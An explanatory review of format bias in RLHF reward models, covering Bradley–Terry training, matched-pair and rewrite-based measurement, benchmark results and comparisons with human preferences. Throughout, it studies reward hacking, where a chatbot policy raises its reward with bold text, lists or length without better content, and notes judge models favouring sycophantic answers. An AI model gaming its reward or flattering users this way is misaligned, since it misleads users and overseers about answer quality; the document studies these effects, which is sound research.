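# Format preference and reward hacking in language models trained with RLHF

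## What is a reward model, and how does it shape the way a chatbot formats its answers?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, the reward. Developers train it on comparisons in which someone picked the better of two responses to the same prompt, so a higher reward means that people would be more likely to pick the response. They then use the reward to train a chatbot. This whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became widely known through ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of 2022.

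Developers want the reward to track quality, but people's choices between answers also depend on how the answers look. A reward model trained to predict those choices therefore also learns about features such as bold text, lists and length. A chatbot trained to maximize the reward can then use these features more, sometimes even when the prompt asks for something else.

Suppose a user asks how to sleep better. One possible answer is a plain sentence: "Keep a regular bedtime, skip coffee after lunch, and make the bedroom dark and quiet." Another gives the same advice in a different layout:

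> **Better sleep**
> - **Timing:** keep a regular bedtime.
> - **Caffeine:** skip coffee after lunch.
> - **Bedroom:** make it dark and quiet.

The example adapts one from Lambert (2025), *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook with revisions through November 2026. In Lambert's version, an early language model answers the sleep question in one sentence, and a later one gives a plan with headings, bullets and more advice. Here the two answers have the same content, which makes it easier to see how training affects layout alone.

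### From demonstrations to a reward model

RLHF starts from a language model that has learned to continue text from the internet. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set out the recipe that became standard, using OpenAI's GPT-3 and 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote example answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to reproduce them, on about 13,000 prompts. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, teaches format before any reward exists. If the example answers to health questions use bullets, the model will tend to use them too.

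The fine-tuned model next produces several responses to each prompt, and labellers rank them. Ouyang and colleagues used about 33,000 prompts for this. In the sleep example, a labeller sees the sentence and the bulleted version side by side and chooses one. The data includes the choice but not the reason for it. One labeller may find bullets easier to scan, another may take them as a sign of thoroughness, and a third may have no real preference and click on whichever looks tidier.

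To turn such choices into a number, developers usually take the fine-tuned language model itself and add a small layer that reads its final internal state and outputs one score. Markdown's asterisks and hyphens reach this network as ordinary text, so nothing in the design separates layout from content. The training rule is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It makes the probability of preferring response y₁ to response y₂, given prompt x, depend only on the difference between their rewards:

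P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If the reward model gives the bulleted answer 1.4 and the sentence 0.4, the gap is 1 and the predicted probability that a labeller picks the bullets is σ(1), about 73%. A gap of 0 means 50%, and a gap of 2 means 88%. For each comparison, with y_w the response that won and y_l the one that lost, training lowers the loss

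L = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

If the reward model scores the bulleted version 1 point higher than the sentence, the loss is 0.31 when the labeller picked the bullets and 1.31 when the labeller picked the sentence. Across many such pairs, if 73 labellers in 100 choose the bulleted version, the average loss is lowest when the gap between the scores is about 1.

The gap between two responses' reward scores reflects how often people chose one over the other, not how much better it was. A slight but widely shared preference for bullets can produce a larger gap than a serious factual error that half the labellers missed. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this loss of information about the strength of preferences as the main weakness of pairwise comparison.

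The loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so rewards of 101.4 and 100.4 would fit the labellers' choices exactly as well as 1.4 and 0.4. The comparisons therefore don't determine the prompt offset, a constant C(x) that can be added to every reward for a prompt x and can differ from prompt to prompt.

### Training the chatbot against the reward

The chatbot in training is called the policy, written π. For each prompt it defines a probability for every possible response, and the aim of the last stage is to shift those probabilities towards responses with high reward without moving too far from the model that supervised fine-tuning produced, the reference model π_ref. In symbols, training looks for the policy that maximises

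E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)),

where the average E runs over prompts and over responses that the policy itself writes. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Here it is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over the policy's own responses, and it equals zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. The number β sets the price of moving away. A large β holds the policy near its starting point, and a small one lets it chase reward more freely.

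If the policy makes a response ten times as likely as it was under the reference model, the log-ratio is about 2.3. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) set β at 0.1 in one group of experiments in *From Lists to Emojis*, a study of format bias. With that β, the penalty for the response is about 0.23, well below the reward gap of 1 between the two sleep answers.

The penalty depends only on how improbable the new behaviour was under the reference model. It is large for gibberish that happens to score well, since the reference model would almost never write it. The reference model already writes bulleted lists quite often, so a model that writes them more often receives only a small penalty.

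Developers can use the reward in several ways. The simplest is best-of-n sampling, in which the chatbot writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. This method doesn't change the chatbot's parameters. If the two sleep answers are the only candidates, the user always gets the bulleted one, even if its reward is only slightly higher.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the method Ouyang and colleagues used, changes the model's parameters. It samples responses from the current policy, scores them with the reward model, and makes the better-scoring ones more likely, while limiting how far each update can go. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) notes that many recent pipelines use methods related to PPO that compare each response's score with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt. The reward model plays the same role in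 these methods.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a chatbot without a separate reward model. It takes pairs of preferred and rejected responses and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one, measured against the reference model. The loss has the Bradley–Terry form, with β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) in place of the reward. The chatbot can therefore learn a preference for bullet points directly from the comparisons. Often, though, a reward model or a judge model (a language model prompted to pick the better response) has labelled the pairs, so the chatbot learns that model's preferences through the labels.

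How much a method can exploit the reward depends partly on where its samples come from. DPO in its basic form trains on a fixed set of pairs, so it can learn only the differences those pairs contain. PPO keeps sampling new responses from the model as it trains. If bulleted answers score higher, the next batch contains more of them, along with variations such as longer lists or extra headings, which the reward model also scores. DPO can work this way too if developers repeatedly sample and label new pairs. Zhang and colleagues found that methods using fresh samples picked up format preferences more strongly than DPO on a fixed set.

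Lambert gives a before-and-after example from Tülu 3, an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. When asked what RLHF is, the version trained only with supervised fine-tuning answered in paragraphs. After DPO, the model opened with prose, then gave a numbered list with bold labels, followed by sections on applications and challenges with bold headings. Lambert considers the information in the two answers similar. The example illustrates the change but covers only one prompt, so it does not measure it. It is still informative because the DPO run used a variant meant to control length.

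Developers seldom go through the stages just once. Ouyang and colleagues described collecting new comparisons of responses from the best current policy and using them to train a new reward model, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes production RLHF as a continuing process. A format that becomes common in one round will therefore appear in many of the responses that labellers compare in the next.

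### Format, format bias and reward hacking

Format here means how a response is laid out or what kind of document it is, not what it says. It includes lists, bold text, length, and whether the response is an essay or an advertisement. Lambert distinguishes format from style in the narrower sense of manner, such as a blunt or warm tone, though the same training shapes both.

A reward model has a format bias when it gives a higher reward to a format that, with the content held fixed, does not make the response better for that prompt. Numbered steps help someone assembling a shelf, so a higher score for them is correct there, but they would make a letter of condolence worse. To test whether a reward model responds to a format at all, researchers use matched pairs of responses that differ in only one feature. Zhang and colleagues took responses containing a pattern such as bold text, removed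 the pattern, and counted how often a model favoured the original. They treat 50% as the unbiased result, and several widely used models favoured the version with bold text far more often than that. This shows that the models prefer bold text, but the preference is a bias only if the bold text did not help the reader, which a win rate does not measure.

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. If the policy learns to put every answer into bullets, its average reward goes up, but users who wanted better advice on sleep gain nothing. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones, whereas a policy that hacks its reward can keep scoring well on prompts it has never seen, because the fault is in the score itself. Typically, real quality rises with the reward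 for part of the training run, then falls as the reward keeps climbing.

Format is an easy target for reward hacking because, as Zhang and colleagues argue, a policy can change its layout far more easily than it can improve its content. In the sleep example, the three hyphens and few asterisks would fit almost any answer, while better advice requires knowing more about sleep. Not every bullet is a hack, though. According to Lambert, average users often like longer and fuller answers, so a policy that provides them has partly learned what it was meant to learn.

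### Three claims that need separate evidence

"The chatbot likes bullet points" can mean three different things, and each calls for its own test.

| Claim | What it describes | A test with the sleep question |
|---|---|---|
| The reward model prefers a format | The scores that the reward model returns | Score the sentence and the bulleted version, and compare |
| The policy has acquired a habit | What the chatbot writes when the prompt leaves the format open | Ask the question many times and count the bulleted answers, before and after training |
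| The policy fails to drop the format on request | What the chatbot writes when the prompt specifies a format | Ask for one plain sentence and check whether bullets appear |

A reward model may strongly favour bullets yet have little effect on a chatbot's formatting if β is high or training is short. A formatting habit may also come from something other than the reward model under study. Llama-3-8B-it, a chatbot from Meta, already used bold text and lists heavily before Zhang and colleagues trained it against any of their reward models, so a count taken only after training is weak evidence that a reward model caused the habit.

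A model that uses bullets for everything by default may still switch to plain prose when a user asks. If it ignores the request, the reward for bullets is only one possible cause. The model may simply follow instructions imperfectly. InstructGPT, the model that Ouyang and colleagues trained, still failed to follow some instructions.

### Where RLHF stands in 2026

When ChatGPT appeared, RLHF made up nearly all of chatbot training after the initial text-prediction stage. As of 2026, it is one part of a longer sequence. The largest addition is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the result, such as whether a math answer is correct or code passes its tests. These rewards can also cover format. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of reward methods, describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with written rules for accuracy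 and format. People can read and change such rules, which is hardly possible with a preference for bold text spread across a reward model's parameters.

For tasks without a checkable answer, developers increasingly use rubrics, lists of criteria for a particular prompt that a judge model applies to each response. Lambert reproduces one for a request to suggest five mysterious artefacts for a museum exhibition. Some of its ten criteria are close to verifiable, such as whether the response suggests exactly five artefacts. Another is whether style and format are consistent, for readability, and that score again depends on the judge model's own preferences. Judge models have also taken over much of the work of comparing responses, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that training on their verdicts may pass on their biases. Lambert mentions a known length bias in GPT-4, an older OpenAI model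 that many developers used as a judge.

Developers still use reward models trained on human preferences alongside the newer verifiable rewards. The last stage of DeepSeek's published recipe for R1 combines verifiable rewards on reasoning problems with reward models for general preferences, and according to Lambert, the leading laboratories still regard human preference data as a competitive advantage. A program can check a proof or code, but it has no answer key for how to sleep better, or for whether the reply should be a sentence or a list.

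## Which formats do reward models favour, and how is this measured?

A reward model returns a score without a reason, so researchers learn what it favours by changing a response and scoring it again. Comparing average scores across unrelated responses can mislead, because if responses with bold text score higher, the cause may be the bold text, or the chatbots that use it may write better answers. A matched pair, meaning two versions of the same response with and without bold text, separates these explanations.

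### How the matched-pair test works

Zhang and colleagues had small open chatbots such as Llama 3 and Gemma 2 answer prompts from LMSYS-Arena, a collection of real conversations in which users compared two chatbots' answers. They made each matched pair by removing one pattern from a response. A model's win rate is the share of pairs in which it favours the version with the pattern, counting ties as half a win.

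To test for a preference for bold text, the bulleted sleep answer would be paired with the same list without the bold. Zhang and colleagues made 200 pairs for each pattern. With that many pairs, chance alone can move the win rate about 7 points above or below 50%, so a result of 55% is weak evidence of a preference, while 90% is strong evidence.

The win rate measures how consistently a reward model favours a pattern, but not how strongly. A model that adds 0.01 to the reward of every response with bold text would have the same 100% win rate as one that adds 3. The size of the difference matters in training because the policy is optimised for reward minus a KL penalty. Some researchers therefore report the average difference in reward. Reward scales vary between models, so comparing these differences across models requires dividing them by the spread of each model's scores.

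### When a rewrite changes more than one thing

Deleting asterisks is easy, but turning a list into a paragraph requires new connecting words, and shortening an answer requires deciding what to drop. Researchers usually have a language model make these last two edits, and it tends to change other things as well. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever edit the researchers had requested.

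They demonstrated the problem by measuring the effect of beginning a film review with a vowel, which should not change its score. They added typos to the reviews that began with a vowel, had GPT-4o rewrite them to begin with a consonant, and scored both versions with FsfairX, an open reward model. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, but GPT-4o had fixed the typos as well as changing the opening. When it rewrote the new version to begin with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6. Both rewrites are free of typos, and comparing them gives the correct difference of 0.

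RATE, short for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator, makes this second comparison the rule. Let Re(y, 1) be a rewrite of response y that has the feature, and Re(y, 0) a rewrite that lacks it. For a response that originally had the feature, the estimated effect is

r(x, Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − r(x, Re(y, 0)),

and for a response that lacked it,

r(x, Re(y, 1)) − r(x, Re(Re(y, 1), 0)).

The double-rewrite method leaves the original response out of the comparison and averages the differences over many responses. As Reber and colleagues added more misspellings to the reviews that began with a vowel, the estimates from simple averages and single rewrites moved away from zero, while the estimate from double rewrites stayed close to zero.

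The correction assumes that the unwanted changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that they affect the reward equally whether or not the feature is present. Bold text probably comes close to meeting both assumptions. Lists are harder to correct for, because a rewriter adds connecting words when it removes bullets and cuts such words when it inserts bullets, so the side effects do not cancel.

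Reber and colleagues also applied RATE to three open reward models, including FsfairX. Simple averages gave a much larger effect of length than RATE did, so they suggested that the apparent length bias of these models may be mostly an artefact of the measurement. They also found that removing a feature from responses that have it can have a different effect from adding it to responses that lack it. Zhang and colleagues only removed patterns, so their results for bold text describe answers in which a chatbot had used it, and may not apply to answers that a chatbot would normally leave plain.

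### Seven preference models in 2024

Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo as a judge, along with six open preference models. The table gives their win rates, in per cent, for five patterns. An "affirmative opening" is a phrase such as "Sure, here are five countries".

| Model | How it compares responses | Bold | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link | Affirmative opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
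| GPT-4 Turbo | Judge model | 89.5 | 86.75 | 80.5 | 87.25 | 88.75 |
| Skywork-Critic | Language model trained to write verdicts | 99.25 | 97.25 | 77.75 | 75 | 85 |
| Pairwise-model | Reads both responses together | 97 | 70.5 | 64.25 | 84.75 | 47.75 |
| FsfairX | Bradley–Terry reward model | 95.5 | 15 | 28.5 | 64.5 | 59.5 |
| OffsetBias | FsfairX retrained to reduce several biases | 77.5 | 28 | 38 | 62 | 30.5 |
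| ArmoRM | Scores several qualities and combines them | 98 | 55 | 34.5 | 27 | 28.5 |
| Zephyr | Reward computed from a DPO-trained chatbot | 37.5 | 26.5 | 72 | 58 | 21 |

Six of the seven models favoured bold text, most of them almost every time. Zephyr was the exception. The seven models agreed on little else. For example, FsfairX favoured the version with emojis in 15% of pairs, while GPT-4 Turbo favoured it in 86.75%. Using FsfairX as the reward model would therefore train a chatbot to use fewer emojis, and using GPT-4 Turbo would train it to use more.

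GPT-4 Turbo's rates include many ties, which reward models that output numerical scores almost never produce. It rated 19% of the bold pairs as ties and chose the plain version in only 1%. It rated 26.5% of the emoji pairs as ties and never chose the version without emojis.

The models also differed on lists, the sixth pattern. ArmoRM was neutral, favouring the list in 50.5% of pairs, while Pairwise-model favoured it in 93.5%. FsfairX favoured it in 68.5%, and OffsetBias, its retrained version, in 84%. The retraining had weakened the preference for bold text but strengthened the preference for lists, which its training data did not address. Reber and colleagues also tested FsfairX and OffsetBias, and concluded that the retraining had reduced length bias by less than it first seemed and might have introduced a penalty for complexity.

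These results date from 2024, and all six open models are small by current standards. The individual numbers will probably become outdated sooner than the finding that the models disagree, since each model learned from different comparisons and in a different way.

### Can style make a wrong answer win?

A reward model that favours bold text may still rank a correct plain answer above a wrong one in bold, depending on how much weight it gives to correctness. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests this with more than 1,300 prompts on general questions, code, mathematics and safety.

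For the general questions, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer and a second one with factual errors, and human annotators checked both. GPT-4o then made two further versions of each answer, so that every answer existed as a short summary, as detailed plain text and as detailed text with Markdown. Three versions of the right answer against three of the wrong one give nine comparisons per prompt:

- In the **easy** comparisons, the correct answer has the richer style.
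- In the **normal** comparisons, both answers have the same style.
- In the **hard** comparisons, the wrong answer has the richer style.

A reward model that ignored style would be equally accurate in all three groups, so the drop in accuracy from easy to hard comparisons measures how much style influences the model. High accuracy on the easy comparisons alone doesn't mean that a model judges content well, because it could achieve this by always choosing the longer answer.

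In one example, an open reward model scored sentences about Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in which a cat is both alive and dead until someone looks. The model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence saying that the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but lowered its score only to 4.47. Adding a closing phrase about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raised its score to 4.66, higher than that of the correct sentence.

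Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the strongest at the time, averaged 70.1% accuracy over all comparisons but only 46.6% when style favoured the wrong answer, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing.

The three styles differ in more than layout, however. The correct answers to general questions averaged 40 tokens (word fragments) in the short version and 351 in the detailed one, so the detailed version also contained much more information. For the safety prompts, the correct answers averaged 385 tokens with Markdown and 172 without it, a difference far too large to come from asterisks and heading marks alone. The benchmark therefore shows that a richer presentation can outweigh correctness, but not that Markdown alone causes the effect.

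### Length and model style in newer reward models

Length bias became well known early, and developers of newer reward models have tried to remove it. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models to see whether this had worked. Three belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, and one of these led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. The fourth comes from the Allen Institute for AI. The fifth is an older OpenAssistant model from 2023, built on the DeBERTa language model.

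The researchers used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, because a solution can grow longer while its answer stays correct. A Llama model attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers kept one correct and one incorrect solution, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively. The same model then expanded the correct solution to an average of 477 words. The researchers measured how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one, first using the short correct solution and then the expanded one. If length has no influence, the two accuracies should match.

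| Reward model | Accuracy with concise correct solution | Accuracy with verbose correct solution | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

DeBERTa could not distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones when they had similar lengths. Its score of 83.7% with the verbose solutions reflects a preference for long text, not mathematical ability. The four newer models are biased against long text. AllenAI-Llama-8B, for instance, preferred the wrong solution to the verbose correct one in almost 44% of cases. Fein and colleagues attribute this reversal to developers overcorrecting for verbosity when they curated the training data.

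A reader may also prefer the concise solution, so a lower score for padding is a fault only when it leads the reward model to pick a wrong answer. Part of the drop could also come from the rewriting, since a small model may make the reasoning harder to follow when it stretches a solution to almost three times its length. The experiment used single rewrites, without RATE's correction.

The reversal may also be specific to padded solutions. In a separate test, Fein and colleagues had each reward model score 64 responses to each of 512 general prompts, and measured the correlation between reward and length among responses to the same prompt. It was slightly positive for all three Skywork models (0.07 to 0.13) and slightly negative for AllenAI-Llama-8B (−0.06). These results give no sign that the Skywork models generally prefer short answers, though longer responses may have scored higher because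 they were better.

The same researchers also looked for a preference for text that resembles a particular language model's output. They measured how probable each of 4,800 responses was under ten models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. To estimate how typical a response was of one model, they took its log-probability per byte under that model and subtracted the median for the other nine. They then correlated this difference with the reward.

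The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in strength, but some were larger. All five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. Skywork-Llama-8B gave lower scores to text typical of the older Llama 2 chatbots. Bias towards a reward model's own family cannot fully explain these results, because the Llama-based reward models also favoured the Qwen style.

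Unlike matched pairs, this test does not hold content fixed. Responses typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct may also be more accurate or complete, in which case a good reward model should score them higher. Fein and colleagues regard the correlations as contamination by style, but it is unclear how much of them is due to style.

### Searching for preferences nobody suspected

All these tests require someone to choose which feature to test. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) automated that step and searched for biases in Skywork-V2-8B, listed as Skywork-Llama-8B in the table above.

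The search starts from a topic, such as requests for a how-to guide. Several chatbots answer prompts on the topic, the reward model scores their answers, and a language model proposes features that seem more common in the high-scoring ones. Other language models rewrite responses to add each feature while changing as little else as possible. The search keeps the features that raise the reward, a language model proposes variations on them, and the cycle repeats.

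A feature counts as a bias only if it raises the average reward and a judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers responses without it. The second condition separates harmful preferences from sensible ones, which a win rate alone cannot do. But if the judge shares one of the reward model's preferences, such as a preference for bold text, the search will not report it as a bias.

Across 20 topics, the search produced 17 candidates, and 10 of them passed both tests on new prompts. Unexpectedly, the reward model often favoured responses with redundant spaces between words. The search found this by accident, from a single sampled response that contained a typo. The language model first proposed spelling errors and then repeated words, both of which lowered the reward. It then proposed extra spaces, which raised the reward by 0.91 on average, and later triple spaces, which raised it by 0.41. The judge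 model preferred the triple-spaced version in only about 3% of comparisons.

The search found this preference for extra spaces on questions about political events and figures. Wang and colleagues then checked other topics and saw it in most but not all of the conversational ones that called for plain text. It is hard to see why a person would want the extra spaces, so this is a clearer case of format bias than most preferences for lists or bold text.

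They also repeated Zhang and colleagues' tests of familiar formats on this newer reward model. Across 512 varied prompts, the model favoured only one of the seven formats, bold text. Across 64 requests for how-to guides, it also strongly favoured lists. An average over all prompts would have hidden this preference for lists, which may well be appropriate for instructions.

Like most earlier work, Wang and colleagues relied on single rewrites. To limit unintended changes, they used rewriting models from three companies and looked for agreement between them. This helps when the models make different mistakes, but not when all three make the same one, such as tidying up typos. In a trial with artificial biases, their search was best at spotting features that only some of the sampled answers had, so it could overlook a format that nearly every chatbot already uses.

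A later method needs fewer examples. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a search that started from 50 response pairs scored by another open reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, and produced six candidate biases, including redundant elaboration and polished or prestigious language.

### From reward scores to a trained policy

In all of these tests, the reward model scores responses that researchers collected or edited. During training, a policy has to produce a feature itself before the reward can reinforce it. If the reference model writes triple-spaced text in one response out of a million, a policy that always wrote it would incur a KL penalty of at least β · log(1,000,000), or about 1.4 with β at 0.1. That is more than three times the average gain of 0.41, and PPO would rarely sample an example to learn from. If the reference model already uses bold text in 40% of its responses, the penalty for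 using it every time could be as low as 0.09. A small reward for bold text could therefore change a chatbot more than a large reward for odd spacing.

Wang and colleagues also note that a policy may never learn some of the biases they found. Reber and colleagues leave open how a measured effect on the reward affects a chatbot trained on that reward. Fein and colleagues did not examine trained policies either, and note that the starting model, training algorithm and sampling may all matter.

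Liu and colleagues report that reward models that did better on RM-Bench tended to produce better policies after PPO. This result concerns the policies' overall performance, not how often they used lists or bold text.

The tests can also miss preferences that training would exploit. Each matched pair varies only one feature, but a policy can change many at once and produce responses very different from those researchers tested. A heading might have no effect on the reward by itself but raise it substantially when combined with a list and a confident opening. Wang and colleagues argue for checking a wide range of features before training because it is hard to predict which ones a policy will use, or when.

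## Do people want the formatting that reward models favour?

A reward model's preference for lists is an error only when lists don't improve the answer. Identifying those cases requires evidence about readers as well as reward scores, and researchers disagree about to what extent the preference is an error.

The case for rewarding lists and bold text is that they help readers. A list lets someone find the third step of a recipe without rereading the whole page, and bold text makes a warning hard to miss. If people choose formatted answers, a reward model that ignored format would predict their choices less accurately. Removing the preference would replace users' taste with that of researchers. LMSYS, the group that ran the voting site Chatbot Arena, accepted part of this argument in *Does style matter?* (2024), writing that people's preferences depend on an answer's style as well as its content.

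The case against is that a reward model can favour the format itself, whether or not it helps. People choose a list for a particular question, but a reward model can learn from their choices that lists are good in general, and then give the same bonus to a list in a letter of condolence. Zhang and colleagues argue that even a preference people really hold can cause problems once a policy is trained to satisfy it. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem in evaluation, where a feature such as length may predict people's preferences at first but stop doing so once developers optimise for it.

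Both sides can be right, since people may like lists in most answers while the reward model gives lists higher scores in all of them. Useful evidence would therefore compare people's preferences with the model's scores on particular answers, and not only how often each favours a list.

### People and models judging the same pairs

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) showed people and models the same matched pairs of answers. They studied five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness (many broad claims instead of a few specific ones). For each feature, they had GPT-4o answer 100 questions, then used RATE's double rewrites to produce one version of each answer with more of the feature and one with less. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. The sycophancy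 questions expressed an opinion, and the vagueness questions were about research on language technology.

Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Crowdworkers in the United States and the United Kingdom judged four of the features, while three of the researchers judged vagueness, which required expertise. Four reward models, all trained on a collection of comparisons called Skywork, scored the same pairs. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro also scored them as judge models.

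The study uses two measures:

- **Skew** is the win rate of the version with more of the feature.
- **Miscalibration** is the share of pairs in which the model's choice differs from that of the human majority.

A model can favour the flattering version as often as people do and still disagree with them often about individual pairs. If people and a model each favour that version in half of the pairs, but never in the same ones, both have a skew of 50%, but the miscalibration is 100% because they disagree on every pair.

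Reward models favoured the version structured with lists in 89.5% of pairs, and people favoured it about equally often. The two disagreed on only about 15% of pairs, the lowest figure for any feature. Their preferences differed much more on the other features. Reward models favoured the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, against 33.7% for people, and the version with more jargon in 47.5%, against 20.9%. Miscalibration exceeded 50% for jargon and vagueness. The judge models differed from people most on length and vagueness, and they favoured the sycophantic version in roughly 75 to 85% of pairs, while people chose it about half the time.

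The miscalibration for structure is low, but only slightly lower than it would be if people and the model chose independently. If each chose the structured version 89.5% of the time, independently of the other, they would disagree on 2 × 0.895 × 0.105, or about 19% of pairs, compared with the observed 15%. The reward models clearly favour structure in general, as people do, but it is unclear whether they score prose higher for the few answers that people would rather read as prose.

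The set-up may also have favoured structure. All the Chatbot Arena questions were single sentences, and crowdworkers were told to pay close attention to "the content and formatting". In the paper's appendix, the instruction for removing structure is the same as the one for removing sycophancy. This is probably a copying error, but if GPT-4o did receive that instruction, the less structured versions may have kept much of their structure.

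The annotators also disagreed with one another. Bharadwaj and colleagues report agreement of 80.7% for structure and 71.9% for length, counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds, which means the three annotators were unanimous on about 42% of the structure pairs and only 16% of the length pairs. Three other annotators could easily have reversed many of the verdicts on length, so part of the miscalibration on length reflects disagreement among people.

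### What people chose in the training data

Bharadwaj and colleagues then examined 2,500 comparisons from the Skywork collection. When only one of the two responses was structured, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. The reward models could therefore have learned both preferences from the annotators' choices.

The rise from 65.5% in the data to 89.5% in the reward models does not by itself show that the models exaggerate the preference, because a model that had learned it perfectly would also show a rise. If two responses differed only in structure, a perfectly trained Bradley–Terry model would score the structured one higher by log(0.655 / 0.345), or about 0.64. Its win rate for structure across such pairs would be 100%, because a win rate counts only which response scores higher.

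Bharadwaj and colleagues also took the difference in a feature between the two responses in each matched pair and correlated it with which response won. A correlation of +1 would mean that the response with more of the feature always wins, and 0 that the feature does not help to predict the winner. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was −0.12 for people's choices, which slightly favoured responses with less of a feature, and +0.36 for the reward model's, which favoured responses with more. If the model scored more consistently than people vote, that could explain a stronger correlation for a given feature, but not one with the opposite sign.

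Structure, such as lists, correlated positively with people's choices even though the overall average was −0.12, and the correlation was higher in the matched pairs than in the training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that annotators notice a feature more when little else differs between two responses.

Zhang and colleagues compared people with GPT-4 on a larger scale, by counting formats in preferred and rejected responses. In about 50,000 comparisons by Chatbot Arena users, preferred responses averaged 192 words and rejected ones 160. In about 170,000 comparisons that GPT-4 judged for AlpacaEval, a chatbot benchmark, the averages were 325 and 239 words. Both people and GPT-4 tended to prefer responses with bold text, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone, though GPT-4's preferences were usually stronger. GPT-4 also favoured emojis and links, but people did not.

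These are raw counts rather than results from matched pairs. The preferences were weaker in UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 had rated helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following separately. Zhang and colleagues think these criteria may have drawn attention away from format.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, searched seven preference datasets without deciding in advance which features to look for. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that here breaks down the difference between two responses into a few recurring features, and had a language model describe each feature. They then used regression to estimate how much each feature changed a response's chance of winning, holding the difference in word count fixed. They left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems.

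People's preference for formatting varied widely between datasets. On Chatbot Arena, Markdown formatting raised the predicted win rate by 19 percentage points. In Community Alignment, where people compared four answers from one language model, writing prose instead of lists lowered the predicted win rate by 48 points, the largest effect of any feature in that dataset. In PRISM, where people discussed contentious subjects such as abortion and religion with 21 models, responses without lists did 5 points better.

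Preferences also differed between individuals. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of Community Alignment's annotators preferred paragraphs to lists, and no other feature divided them as much. One annotator said a list made a cycling route easier to read and understand. A reward model trained on everyone's choices together will favour lists for the minority too, unless the prompt indicates what they want.

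In Community Alignment, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered a response's predicted win rate by 34 points, although most annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues looked at the examples and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the prompt, as in a request for outfits for a formal event. They warn that a reward model could learn to penalise the subject even when a user asks about it. A reward model could similarly learn to favour lists from prompts where they help and then favour them where they don't, though this study did not test reward models for either effect.

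### How leaderboards separate style from substance

Leaderboards face the same dispute, because a chatbot may win votes through its formatting. Chatbot Arena shows users answers from two anonymous chatbots, asks which is better, and turns the votes into scores with a Bradley–Terry model. In August 2024 LMSYS added four style terms to it:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄).

Here β is a chatbot's strength, and the z terms are the differences between the two answers in length, headings, bold text and lists. Each difference is divided by the total for both answers and then normalised, so that a gap of 20 tokens matters more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. The regression estimates the strengths and the style coefficients γ together, but the style-controlled ranking uses only the strengths.

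Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. Between two equally strong chatbots, one unit of the length term raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 56%, while one unit of the list term raises it to just under 51%. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111. Answers with lists tend to be longer, so much of the apparent preference for lists may be a preference for length or for the extra content.

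These small coefficients seem to conflict with the 19 points that Movva and colleagues found for Markdown on the same site. Both analyses control for length, but only LMSYS's controls for which chatbot wrote the answer. If stronger chatbots use more Markdown, some of the 19 points are due to the quality of their answers. Movva and colleagues also combined several kinds of formatting into one feature and analysed a different set of votes.

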